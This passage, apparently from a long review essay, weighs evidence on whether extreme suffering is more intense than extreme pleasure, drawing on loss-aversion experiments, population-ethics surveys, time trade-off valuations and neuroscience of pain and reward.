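If λ is a constant, people should be loss averse over $5 as well as $5,000. Mrkva and colleagues (2020) reported this pattern, with a λ well above 1 even when people could lose only 2 to 7 euros. Zeif and Yechiam think the result came from the method, which used lists of gambles with a fixed prize and steadily rising losses, most of them smaller than the prize. Mistakes on such a list mostly push the estimate of λ upwards. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that in one version, with a prize of $100 and losses of $10 to $100, a person answering at random would appear to have a λ of about 3.5.

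They first repeated the original task online and got the original result, with only 23% of people willing to toss a coin to win or lose the same small sum. Showing the gambles in random order, instead of with rising losses, lowered the average λ from 1.59 to 1.32. They then balanced the list, so that the possible win was $6 and the possible loss was $4, $5, $6, $7 or $8. Now 51% accepted the even bet and the average λ was 0.92. λ was slightly lower when people chose between the gamble and "get 0" than when they accepted or rejected the gamble, presumably because rejecting feels like leaving things as they are.

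Loss aversion did appear at higher stakes, with λ at 1.16 when losses averaged $40 and 1.54 for sums around $100. But these choices were hypothetical, and Rakow and colleagues found little change when they multiplied the stakes by 100, from pence to pounds. Their analysis may understate the effect of stakes because it left out people who refused every gamble, most of whom faced large possible losses in pounds.

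Loss aversion over a few dollars seems to be a product of the experimental method, while loss aversion over larger sums seems real but smaller than the textbook figure. Even the aversion to larger losses may have little to do with how minds weigh pleasure and pain. Someone who weighed them evenly would still have reason to refuse a coin flip for $1,000 if losing meant missing the rent and winning meant a better holiday.

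### Whether losses feel worse or people only avoid them more

All these figures describe choices. People might avoid losses because losing feels worse than winning feels good, or because they wrongly expect it to. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* by comparing predicted feelings with actual ones.

In their first experiment, 54 people either played or watched a guessing game with playing-card suits. Players started with $5 and finished $4 up or $4 down, depending on which version they played. They then rated their happiness every 30 seconds for two minutes. The watchers, asked how they would have felt, predicted that losing $4 would change their mood more than winning $4 would, but the players who had won were no happier than those who had lost.

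In the second study, 51 students received $5 and tossed a coin to win another $5 or lose $3. Most people in a separate group had been unwilling to risk as much as $3 on this bet. The students predicted that losing $3 would affect them more than winning $5. Winners felt about as good as they had expected, but losers felt better than expected, straight away and ten minutes later. Before the toss, those who went on to lose mostly expected to dwell on their disappointment. Afterwards, most of them were thinking that they still had $2 more than when they arrived.

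That consolation is a weakness of the experiment, because few real losses leave people better off than when they started. Another weakness is that the sums were unequal. If losing a dollar felt 1.5 times as bad as winning a dollar feels good, losing $3 would have an effect of 4.5 units and winning $5 an effect of 5, so the loss would have the smaller effect even though losses hurt more per dollar. Only the first experiment used equal sums, and it had so few players in each group that it could easily have missed a modest difference. Kermer and colleagues allow that losing $7,500 might affect people more than winning $10,000, but they think the loss would affect people less than those people expect.

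Their main point, that people overestimate how bad a loss will feel, is more secure, and other research also supports it. In a review of the psychology and neuroscience of loss aversion, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) note that how happy people feel after winning or losing is unrelated to how loss averse they are when they choose. People with generalised anxiety disorder avoid risk more than others but are not unusually loss averse.

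The results differ for much larger changes in people's finances. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* (Dawson and Johnson, 2026) used 17 years of a British household survey, with 125,026 responses from 13,969 people. Each year, people said whether their finances had improved, worsened or stayed about the same over the past year, and which of these they expected over the next year. Their answers to 12 questions about their psychological well-being, such as whether they had lost sleep over worry, gave a score from 0 to 36.

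Dawson and Johnson compared each person's well-being in different years, allowing for other changes in their circumstances. They took "about the same" as the baseline and estimated how much well-being rose when people were better off and how much it fell when they were worse off. They did the same for what people expected. The ratio is the fall divided by the rise.

| | Better off | Worse off | Ratio |
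|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with a year ago | +0.519 | −1.063 | 2.05 |
| Expected a year from now | +0.094 | −0.582 | 6.19 |

The first ratio is close to the traditional estimates of λ, although it comes from reported well-being, not gambles. It may differ from Kermer and colleagues' result because a bad year is harder to explain away than a lost coin toss. But the survey did not ask how much better or worse off people were. If people who say "worse off" have typically lost more than people who say "better off" have gained, the ratio will be too high. For example, someone who loses their job may lose their entire salary, while few people double theirs. Dawson and Johnson adjust for social and economic circumstances to reduce this problem, but they can't rule it out.

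The well-being questions were designed to detect distress, so they may also register a new worry more readily than a new pleasure. The data are correlational, so some people may expect to be worse off because they already feel low.

### Dread

The second ratio suggests that dreading a loss affects people about six times as much as looking forward to a gain. Dawson and Johnson offer two reasons. The loss itself would feel about twice as bad as the gain would feel good, so there is more to dread than to savour. They attribute the remaining factor of about three to dread being the more powerful emotion. Dread is purely unpleasant, while the pleasure of looking forward to a holiday is mixed with impatience for it to start.

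The ratio of 6.19 is much less certain than it looks because its denominator, the effect of expecting a gain, is small and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.026 to 0.163. With the effect of dread fixed at 0.582, the ratio could be anywhere from about 3.6 to 22. It is safer to say that expecting a loss clearly lowered well-being and expecting a gain hardly raised it. Dread lowered well-being only about half as much as actually being worse off did.

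A threat has to work before any harm happens, so a person who receives one may pay partly to avoid the harm and partly to stop dreading it. Under the assumptions of Dawson and Johnson's model, someone with a λ of 2 who faces a delayed coin toss for $100 would pay up to $25 to get out of it if they feel nothing while they wait. If they also feel dread and hope, and dread is twice as strong, they would pay up to $36.25 to get out of the same toss.

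A longer wait gives dread more time to build up. In an experiment by the economist George Loewenstein, people would pay more to avoid an electric shock in a year's time than one in three days. A more distant threat might therefore be more powerful, contrary to the usual assumptions about impatience. The evidence that dread changes real decisions is weaker. In the British data, people whose dread most outweighed their hope rated their willingness to take risks at 5.11 out of 10, compared with 5.63 for those at the other end. After Dawson and Johnson accounted for both loss aversion and personality, this link was no longer statistically significant, but a similar link with impatience was.

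Dread could make threats more effective without making the threatened experience any worse. Someone might pay a lot to avoid months of worry about an operation that turns out to hurt very little.

### From λ to torture and bliss

Even if λ were exactly 2 for everyone, in their feelings as well as their choices, that wouldn't support the conclusion that the worst suffering is about twice as far from neutral as the best pleasure.

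Loss aversion is measured by comparing a loss with a gain of the same amount, but torture and bliss are not equal amounts of anything. The value function also has no upper or lower limit. If ρ is 0.88, larger gains are always better and larger losses always worse, so the formula contains no best gain or worst loss to compare. The intensity of real feelings must have a limit, but as with the slopes in Brown's rat experiment, we can't tell where that limit is from how steeply intensity rises near the middle.

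Extrapolating from small stakes to large ones is unreliable even if the formula is right. Tversky and Kahneman's more general version allows different exponents for gains and losses. Suppose one person finds losing $1 twice as bad as gaining $1 is good, and has an exponent of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses. At $1 million, the loss is about eight times as bad as the gain is good. For a second person who also has the two-to-one ratio at $1 but has the exponents swapped, the $1 million loss is only half as bad as the gain is good. An experimenter using stakes of a few dollars would struggle to tell these two people apart, because they would behave almost identically.

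The reference point also differs from the neutral point. Someone with severe back pain who wins $10 may go from feeling very bad to slightly less bad. The $10 is a gain in prospect theory, but the person's mood stays below neutral.

λ varies with the experiment's design and participants, which weakens the argument that it reflects a general negativity bias that would also appear at the extremes of suffering and pleasure. A general bias should not reverse because an experimenter has widened the range of possible losses, or depend so heavily on whether the participants are students.

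The same inference would also have to apply to people who are loss tolerant, as about half of Americans appear to be. Their greatest pleasures should then be more intense than their worst pains, but hardly anyone would believe this because of how they bet. Someone who gladly risks $12 to win $10 on a coin toss could still refuse to endure five minutes of torture in return for five minutes of any pleasure they can imagine.

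## Direct comparisons of extreme suffering and extreme pleasure

The most direct way to test peak asymmetry is to ask people how much intense pleasure would make up for a period of intense suffering. Few researchers have tried this, and most asked about suffering their participants could only imagine.

### Surveys about torture and bliss

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues carried out the most careful of these surveys in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). They paid Americans 35 cents to take part through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do short paid tasks.

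In the first study, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants. In one version, some inhabitants were always extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Participants said what percentage of inhabitants would have to be happy for it to be better for this world to exist than not. In the other version, every inhabitant had both kinds of feeling, and participants said what percentage of the time they would have to be happy. The average answer was about 75% in both versions, or three parts happiness to one part suffering.

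Someone who gives this answer may think that torture is three times as far from neutral as falling in love, or that the two are equally intense but suffering matters three times as much morally. Falling in love also may not be the greatest pleasure, whereas torture is probably close to the worst suffering.

Two further studies help separate these possibilities. In the first, 356 people saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. Levels −1 and +1 were barely distinguishable from neutral. Each person considered one combination of mild or extreme happiness with mild or extreme suffering. In the second, 278 people considered mild happiness and mild suffering of exactly equal intensity. They read that the inhabitants themselves would consider an hour of one followed by an hour of the other neutral overall.

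| Feelings compared | Happiness needed | Happy to unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Falling in love and torture, in different people | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Falling in love and torture, in the same person | 75.0% | 3.0 |
| Extreme happiness and extreme suffering | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness and extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness and mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 |
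| Equally intense mild feelings, in different people | 61.8% | 1.6 |
| Equally intense mild feelings, in the same person | 60.4% | 1.5 |

The last column divides the average happy share by the average unhappy share. This ratio is only a rough guide, because people's own ratios can be very different from it. If one person answers 50% and another 99%, their average of 74.5% gives a ratio of about 3, although their own ratios are 1 and 99.

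When the feelings were equally intense, people still wanted about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. That part of the asymmetry must be moral, provided they accepted what the instructions said about intensity. But 37% of participants in effect weighed the two equally, answering either 50% or 51%, and 51% was the most common answer.

People wanted more happiness relative to suffering when both were extreme, at a ratio of 2.6. If suffering gets the same extra moral weight at every intensity, dividing 2.6 by 1.6 implies that the worst suffering is about 1.6 times as intense as the best bliss. The same calculation for torture and falling in love gives about 1.9. This is modest support for peak asymmetry. But people may also give suffering more moral weight as it gets more intense, which could explain the higher ratio without any difference in intensity. Caviola and colleagues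 equalised the intensity of only the mild feelings, because they expected people to find equally intense extremes hard to imagine.

The other combinations give a stronger reason for caution. On the scale participants saw, extreme happiness is a hundred times as far from neutral as mild suffering, so a world would have more happiness than suffering if about 1% of its people were extremely happy and the rest slightly unhappy. Participants wanted 62% to be extremely happy. They also thought a world could be worth having with 82% of people barely happier than neutral and 18% in the worst suffering imaginable. For every 100 people, that is 82 points of happiness against 1,800 points of suffering. If people hardly respond to a hundredfold difference in intensity, their answers are weak evidence about whether the worst suffering is two or three times as intense as the best pleasure.

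The wording of the question also affects the answers a lot. When the researchers asked in a pilot how many times more happy people than unhappy people there would have to be, the median answer was 8.5. When they asked for percentages, the median ratio was between 3 and 4, though the two questions are mathematically equivalent.

In the first study, Caviola and colleagues also asked whether people would relive the worst day of their lives to relive the happiest. This is closer to comparing the worst suffering with the best pleasure, since it concerns a person's own experiences and keeps duration equal. Women were less willing than men, with average ratings of 3.23 and 3.96, and answers varied widely within each sex. But reliving a day also means repeating its events, so someone whose worst day was the day their brother died might refuse because they can't bear for him to die again.

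### The dispute over MacAskill's summary

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill reported that people in this research were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one.

He was describing a later study by the same team, in which 157 people imagined a world of one million people with neutral lives. They rated how much better or worse the world would be if it had one more person, at either +100 or −100. On a seven-point scale, they put the world with the extra happy person 1.06 points above the midpoint and the world with the extra unhappy person 0.92 points below it. The difference between these two distances could easily have been due to chance.

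Critics who prioritise reducing suffering objected that MacAskill had left out the studies in which people wanted more happiness than suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* summarises the same research as evidence of a "weak asymmetry".

MacAskill's summary was accurate for the one study, but the critics are right that it gives a misleading impression of the research as a whole. The symmetrical result also came from a coarse measure. One person makes little difference among a million, so many participants may have raised their rating one step for the happy person and lowered it one step for the unhappy one, even if they thought the second change was much larger. In a pilot, 101 people rated using a magical machine to create a happy person at 4.4 out of 7, barely better than neutral, and using it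 to create an unhappy one at 1.4, close to the worst possible rating. Participants in these studies don't seem to have had settled views that a single question could reveal.

Neither side's evidence bears much on whether the worst suffering is more intense than the best pleasure, because the dispute is about how much moral value people place on happy and unhappy lives. Someone could weigh the two equally and still believe that torture is far more intense than any pleasure.

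### Which parts of the day people would skip

In an unpublished survey, the psychologists Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene asked 8,500 people about their own lives. Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip the tough stuff* quotes MacAskill's description of the survey.

At random times, participants wrote down what they were doing and how long it would last. They then said whether they would skip to the end of it if doing so had no negative consequences. The activity would still happen, but they would not experience it. Someone making tea, for example, would go straight to drinking it.

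People said they would skip 40% of their lives. Their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and for more than 10% of them, the bad outweighed the good.

These figures allow a rough comparison of intensity. Suppose people would skip 40 of every 100 hours and keep 60, and that the kept hours are worth one unit each on average. The kept hours then total 60 units, and the skipped hours cancel nearly 36 of them, so each skipped hour is worth about −0.9 on average. By this calculation, an ordinary bad hour is about as far from neutral as an ordinary good one, which counts against the idea that bad feelings are more intense at every level.

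The survey still has little bearing on extremes. Someone passing a kidney stone is unlikely to answer questions about it. The sample was also richer and better educated than the population, and the survey did not account for prisoners or homeless people. Wanting to skip something is also an imperfect sign that it feels bad. A passenger flying to see a close friend may want to skip a pleasant flight to arrive sooner.

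### People's best and worst experiences

*Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019) describes a pilot study by the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies conscious experience. Mechanical Turk workers named the three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences of their lives and rated each one out of 10. They had chosen the task themselves and received $1.75. Gómez-Emilsson discarded 13 of the 110 responses because bots appeared to have written them.

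People most often listed falling in love (42 times) and the birth of a child (41) among their best experiences, and the death of their father (19) and childbirth (16) among their worst. The death of a mother averaged 9.4 for pain, and the birth of a child averaged 9.2 for pleasure. Kidney stones averaged only 6.0 for pain, but ratings varied greatly among the nine people who listed them.

People rated pleasure and pain on separate scales, and nothing in the task required a 9 on one to match a 9 on the other, so the two high ratings don't show that the best and worst experiences are almost equally intense. A mother who listed childbirth among her worst experiences and the arrival of her child among her best could probably have said which was further from neutral, but nobody asked for that comparison. The survey also didn't specify whether an "experience" meant a minute or a month, or whether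 pain meant physical or emotional pain.

Gómez-Emilsson's main conclusion is that pleasure and pain both have long tails, meaning that most experiences are mild but a few are many times more intense. If he is right, a pain rated 10 could be far more than twice as intense as a pain rated 5.

Some of his evidence comes from people who devised pain scales. The entomologist Justin Schmidt let more than 80 species of insect sting him and rated the pain from 1 to 4. He describes each level as about ten times as painful as the one below, so a bullet ant sting at level 4 would hurt about ten times as much as a harvester ant sting at level 3, and about a thousand times as much as a sting at level 1. Patients with cluster headaches, which cause attacks of extreme pain around one eye, use a scale on which level 10 is ten times as intense as level 5.

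Further evidence comes from the pilot, in which a quarter of participants said their worst experience was at least four times as bad as their second worst. Gómez-Emilsson simulated 100 people who had each lived about 17,000 days, roughly 45 years. When the badness of their days followed a bell curve, nobody's worst day was more than about 1.3 times as bad as their second worst, but much larger ratios were common when it followed a long-tailed distribution.

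The simulation probably makes the case look stronger than it is. It draws every day from a single distribution, but real lives mix many ordinary days with occasional disasters such as a car crash. That mixture could produce a large gap between the worst day and the next worst even without a long tail. People also use phrases like "ten times worse" loosely.

Gómez-Emilsson thinks that pleasure has a long tail as well as pain, so even if he is right, long tails don't support peak asymmetry. They make the answer more sensitive to small differences in how fast pain and pleasure grow. Nobody has measured either rate, but suppose that both start at the same intensity, and that with each of ten steps up a rating scale, pain doubles and pleasure grows by half. After ten steps, pain has grown 1,024-fold and pleasure about 58-fold, so the worst pain is nearly 18 times as intense as the best pleasure.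 If the two growth rates were swapped, the best pleasure would be nearly 18 times as intense as the worst pain.

### States worse than death

Health economists assign numbers to very bad conditions to calculate quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. A year with an illness usually counts as between the two, but some conditions have negative values because people would rather be dead than live with them.

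The method, called *time trade-off*, involves asking people how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition. Hoogenboom and Lipman (2025), in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, explain the version that researchers use with a common health questionnaire. Someone chooses between living for ten years with a condition and living for T years in full health, and the interviewer varies T until they have no preference. If every year counts equally, the value U of a year with the condition is:

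U = T / 10

Someone who considers four healthy years as good as ten years with severe arthritis gives the arthritis a value of 0.4.

This formula can't produce a negative number, so people who would rather die at once than live with the condition get a different choice. One option is ten years of full health followed by ten years with the condition. The other is T years of full health followed by death. When they have no preference, the two options have equal value, so 10 + 10U = T, and therefore:

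U = (T − 10) / 10

Suppose a woman considers six healthy years as good as ten healthy years followed by ten years of unrelenting pain. She would give up four healthy years to avoid ten years of pain, so each year of pain has a value of −0.4.

The lowest value anyone can express is −1, when T is zero. This means giving up all ten healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones. Someone who would give up 50 healthy years gets the same score, because they have only ten to offer.

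This floor comes from the design. If H healthy years come before D years with the condition, the formula becomes U = (T − H)/D and the lowest possible value is −H/D. With ten healthy years first, values could go down to −10 for a year of pain and about −3,650 for a day of pain. So the absence of official values below −1 is no evidence that suffering is at most as bad as good health is good. Even with the usual ten healthy years and ten years with the condition, correcting for loss aversion with a λ of 2 would lower the floor to −2 under Hoogenboom and Lipman's formula.

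The top of the scale doesn't represent the best pleasure either. It represents full health, and someone in full health may spend the day answering emails and cooking pasta. A value of −1 means a year with the condition is as far below being dead as a year in full health is above it. If ordinary healthy life feels only slightly better than neutral, −1 could represent fairly mild misery. The conditions also include problems with walking, washing and dressing, so people may reject them because they would hate to depend on others.

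In time trade-off studies, many people judge that a life can be worse than no life, and some would give up a decade of good health to avoid one. This is consistent with peak asymmetry but could also be true without it. These judgements also come mostly from healthy people. Patients tend to rate their own conditions as less bad than the general public does, and the gap grows with severity. Healthy people may overlook how well patients adapt, though patients may also have forgotten what good health was like.

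### Paying to avoid pain

Researchers can also ask people what they would pay to avoid a pain, as Loewenstein did with hypothetical electric shocks. Real shocks and real payments would make the answers more reliable, but researchers would still be comparing only pain with money. To test peak asymmetry, they would also have to compare pleasure with money.

A direct comparison would also need the price the same person would pay for a pleasure. If someone would pay $20 to avoid a shock and $10 for a massage of the same length, the shock is about twice as far from neutral as the massage, provided that they value each dollar equally and are paying only for how the shock and massage feel. But they might pay extra to avoid the shock because they dread it or fear that it will injure them.

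The method also stops working near the extremes, because nobody can pay more than they have. A student with $500 and a millionaire might both give up everything to end their torture, and the millionaire's suffering would then appear 2,000 times as bad. Some people would also spend everything they own on a drug that gives them intense pleasure. If someone would pay that much for either relief or pleasure, the two prices are equal, and we can't tell from them which feeling is stronger. Prices work better for comparing mild pains with mild pleasures.

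### How long extreme feelings last

The philosopher David Benatar points out that severe pain can last for months, while the most intense pleasures are brief. An orgasm lasts seconds, but pain from a damaged nerve can continue for years. This difference is hard to deny in most human lives, and it is one of the stronger reasons to think severe suffering could outweigh intense pleasure over a lifetime.

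However, this argument is about hedonic balance, which depends on duration as well as intensity. If a person's worst pain and greatest pleasure are equally far from neutral, but the pain lasts 100 hours and the pleasure one minute, the pain contributes 6,000 times as much to the total.

Duration might still affect the peak if pain becomes more intense because it doesn't stop. Gómez-Emilsson describes a joint injury that he usually rated at 2 out of 10. After hours of coping, he had less capacity to absorb the stress, and the pain would rise to 3 until he rested. Health economists have also found that some people would choose to live with a severe condition for a limited time but would rather be dead if it lasted longer. The formulas above can't represent this because they assume that the tenth year of a condition is as bad as the first.

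If suffering builds on itself in this way and pleasure fades, the worst moment of a long illness may be worse than anything a brief injury could cause, while a long pleasure would not reach a higher peak than a brief one. That would support peak asymmetry. But one person's account of a sports injury is weak evidence for it, and the health economists' finding has another explanation. Someone might put up with a month of pain to say goodbye to their family but see no reason to endure another ten years, even if the pain never got worse.

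Intense pleasures may also last longer than Benatar's comparison suggests. Someone who has just fallen in love, for instance, may feel elated on and off for weeks. The elation isn't always at its peak, but the pain of a long illness usually varies too.

### Memory and inexperience

Most of these studies depend on people remembering or imagining feelings. *Measuring affect dynamics*, a guide to studying emotions in daily life, notes that people rating past experiences give too much weight to the most intense and final moments. In well-known experiments, people preferred a longer painful procedure to a shorter one when the extra time was less painful, even though it added to the total pain.

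People remember intense moments well, which helps when studying peaks. But how an experience ended can distort the memory of its peak. Labour often ends with the arrival of a wanted child, which may make the pain seem less bad afterwards. A love affair that ended in betrayal may seem less blissful than it was. Nobody knows whether these distortions make suffering or pleasure look weaker overall.

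A bigger weakness is that few respondents have been near either extreme. One question the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted researchers to answer was what past torture victims think about such trades. Until someone asks them, claims about torture rest mainly on the judgements of people who have never undergone it.

The same problem applies to pleasure. One reader commenting on *Can we trust wellbeing surveys* said they would take most of their worst days after therapy over most of their best days before it. If that is accurate, they would have badly underestimated how good life could feel before they had therapy.

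Some people report pleasures far beyond the ordinary. Gómez-Emilsson collects accounts from meditators who enter states of deep absorption and from the minority of people with temporal lobe epilepsy who have ecstatic seizures. A 64-year-old woman described an immense joy and a feeling of unbelievable harmony with the world. Four of the 97 people in the pilot listed MDMA among their three best experiences. If about 12% of them had tried it, as some surveys of drug use suggest, then around a third of those who had tried it put it on their list.

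Prince Myshkin, the epileptic hero of Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*, believes that people would gladly give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he feels before a seizure. Dostoevsky had epilepsy too and was probably drawing on his own seizures. Taken literally, trading ten years for five seconds would make the bliss about 63 million times as intense as an average moment of the life given up. Hardly anyone would accept that figure. We should be just as wary when someone in agony says that no future happiness could make up for it, because in both cases the feeling may distort the judgement as well as inform it.

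These reports are the best evidence in this area against peak asymmetry. They show that the greatest pleasures may be much more intense than most people assume, and that surveys of ordinary people will miss them. Surveys may also miss the worst pains, but probably to a lesser extent. About one person in ten has a kidney stone at some point, while ecstatic seizures are very rare. People are therefore more likely to have felt severe pain than comparable bliss, and may conclude that pain can be more intense than pleasure simply because they have felt more of its range.

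### People who refuse any trade

Some people say that no amount of pleasure could make up for extreme suffering. A question in *AMA Tobias Baumann Center for Reducing Suffering*, an online discussion, describes a poll in a Facebook group for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The most popular answer was that even an almost infinite number of extremely happy days could not outweigh one day of drowning in lava. Some commenters said the same about a one in a googol chance (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros) of spending a minute in lava. The group's members chose whether to vote, and many of them had probably thought about suffering far more than most people.

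A small pilot by Rozin and Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues describe, suggests that this refusal is not the strongest possible evidence for peak asymmetry, even though it seems to imply an infinite ratio. They asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of "similarly intense pleasure". All 14 refused to press it. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody gave a number below 800. In another version, the button gave a minute of pleasure to each of several people, and all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough.

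Participants in this experiment read that the pleasure was as intense as the pain, so the pain being more intense can't explain their refusals unless they ignored this. A simpler explanation is that they didn't want to hurt a stranger to please someone else. Voters in the lava poll may have had a similar moral objection.

People's behaviour also conflicts with a total refusal to trade extreme suffering for pleasure. Most people will drive to the beach, even though their chance of burning to death in a crash is far greater than one in a googol. They may be treating small risks as zero, and they decide while comfortable, so this doesn't prove that they weigh agony correctly. But it suggests that "no amount" overstates what they believe about their own lives.

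A better study would recruit people who have experienced both extremes. Gómez-Emilsson hoped to extend his pilot to people with cluster headaches and to users of 5-MeO-DMT, a psychedelic whose effects some describe as far more intense than ordinary life. People in both groups could say from experience whether they would accept five minutes of a cluster headache in exchange for five minutes on the drug.

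## Evidence from brains and animal behaviour

People who answer surveys about torture and bliss rely on memory or imagination. Neuroscientists can study pain and pleasure as they happen, and animals can show what they will endure for a reward without understanding a question. Experiments of these kinds have separated the unpleasantness of pain from its sensation, and the enjoyment of a reward from the motivation to get it.

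### Pain and its unpleasantness

The philosopher Adam Shriver writes in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* (2014) that morphine often leaves people aware of their pain but less troubled by it. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015), Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues explained the difference to a patient by comparing pain to a radio. A pain's strength is like the volume, and its unpleasantness is like how much the sound bothers you. Only the unpleasantness is valence, so a pain could be a very strong sensation without being far below neutral.

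Brain damage sometimes separates the two more completely. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia recognise that something is painful but hardly react to it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases, including a patient from 1928 who could tell sharp objects from dull ones but did not find the sharp ones unpleasant.

Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, seems to do something similar in rats. *Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture* describes an experiment in which rats received a painful injection in one compartment of a box. Rats with intact brains then avoided that compartment (184 seconds there, compared with 305 before the injection). Rats with the damage did not avoid it (365 seconds, compared with 316), although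 they still seemed to feel the pain. Shriver cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which exciting this region made rats avoid a place where nothing had hurt them.

Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, found a more precise target in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Using tiny microscopes fixed to the heads of mice, they saw that some cells there responded to painful heat, cold and pinpricks. They then genetically altered the cells that a pinprick had activated so that a drug could switch them off. With these cells off, the mice still noticed the pinprick and pulled their paws away, but they paid less attention to the paw afterwards and tried less hard to escape. On a track painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, they visited the ends more often and stayed longer.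 They were no less anxious than before in a standard test and still preferred sugar water to plain water.

It is less clear which parts of the human brain make pain unpleasant. Roger, the patient who heard the radio comparison, had lost almost all of his anterior cingulate cortex, 90% of his insula (another region linked to unpleasantness) and his entire amygdala to a viral infection. In three of four trials with his hand in water at 0 °C, his ratings still reached the top of the scale, and he pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for healthy men. These results are evidence that the missing regions aren't necessary for pain to be unpleasant, and Feinstein and colleagues suggest that they may regulate suffering more than they produce it.

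Results in rats also vary with the kind of pain. *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* reports that damage to the cingulate did not stop rats from learning to avoid electric shocks in the long term. Sensation and unpleasantness seem to be separable, but nobody can yet identify a part of the brain whose activity shows how bad a pain feels.

### Liking and wanting

Neuroscientists similarly distinguish liking a reward (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to get it). They study liking in animals by watching their faces. Rats, monkeys and human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

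In the 1980s, most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food harder but didn't seem to enjoy it more.

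People with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, also rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as anyone else, even when they are apathetic about getting them. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they kept choosing the cocaine.

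Not everyone accepts a sharp division between wanting and enjoying. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) points out that rats given drugs that block dopamine lick sugar water in shorter bursts, just as they do when the sugar is diluted. By that measure, the drugs seem to reduce enjoyment. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that the two diverge mostly when drugs, disease or an experimenter interferes with dopamine. If that is right, what an animal pursues is a fair guide to what it enjoys in ordinary life, but a worse one in studies of addictive drugs and brain stimulation, where the rewards seem most intense.

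Researchers have also found several small "hedonic hotspots" in the brain, where the right chemical makes a rat respond more strongly to sweetness. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge describes the system for liking as smaller and more fragile than the one for wanting, and suggests that this is why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. This could help explain why so few people report extreme bliss. But rare cases of ecstatic seizures suggest that a state can be hard to reach and still be very far above neutral.

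### Shriver's argument for two systems

Shriver uses both distinctions to argue that pleasure and pain are different kinds of experience, and not opposite ends of one scale.

He first argues against the Epicurean idea that pleasure is just the absence of pain. Different brain regions seem to be essential to each. For example, damage to the ventral pallidum can leave people unable to feel pleasure, and researchers don't associate that region with unpleasantness. He also draws on a review by Baumeister and colleagues to argue that pleasure and pain don't simply play opposite roles in our psychology.

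Shriver then rejects the idea that a unit of enjoyment raises well-being as much as a unit of suffering lowers it. His evidence includes a study in which people recorded their feelings and the day's events for 56 days. On days with similar numbers of events that outsiders rated as good and bad, people reported more negative feeling than positive. This is evidence of negativity bias, since similar events had unequal effects. But it doesn't show that a unit of negative feeling lowers well-being more than a unit of positive feeling raises it, because the bad events may have produced more units of feeling. Shriver discusses a related reply from the philosopher James Griffin, that if three units of pleasure make up for only one of pain, we could relabel the three as one and restore the symmetry.

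Shriver's most original argument compares how suffering and pleasure relate to desire, so it doesn't need units for either. He claims that you can't suffer without some desire for the suffering to stop. A prisoner under torture may want even more strongly to protect his comrades, but he still wants the pain to end. Pleasure has no such link to desire. People can enjoy something intensely without wanting it to continue, and can badly want something that gives them little pleasure. Research on dopamine supports the claim about pleasure well.

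It is harder to test whether an animal can find pain unpleasant without being motivated to avoid it. *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* (Fuchs, Peng and colleagues, 2014) reviews the methods for measuring the unpleasantness of pain in rodents, which rely on whether the animal escapes or avoids the painful stimulus. An animal that found a pain unpleasant but had no motivation to avoid it would therefore look the same as one that didn't mind the pain. Researchers can detect pleasure without motivation because they can measure pleasure separately, from the rat's facial expressions. So the difference Shriver sees between pleasure and pain could come partly from how researchers test for them.

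The link between displeasure and avoidance looks weaker in studies that use facial expressions to measure reactions to unpleasant tastes. Shriver himself describes rats that ate eagerly when researchers stimulated their motivation, even though their expressions suggested that they disliked the food. He uses this to show that wanting doesn't require pleasure, but it also suggests that an animal can pursue something it finds unpleasant.

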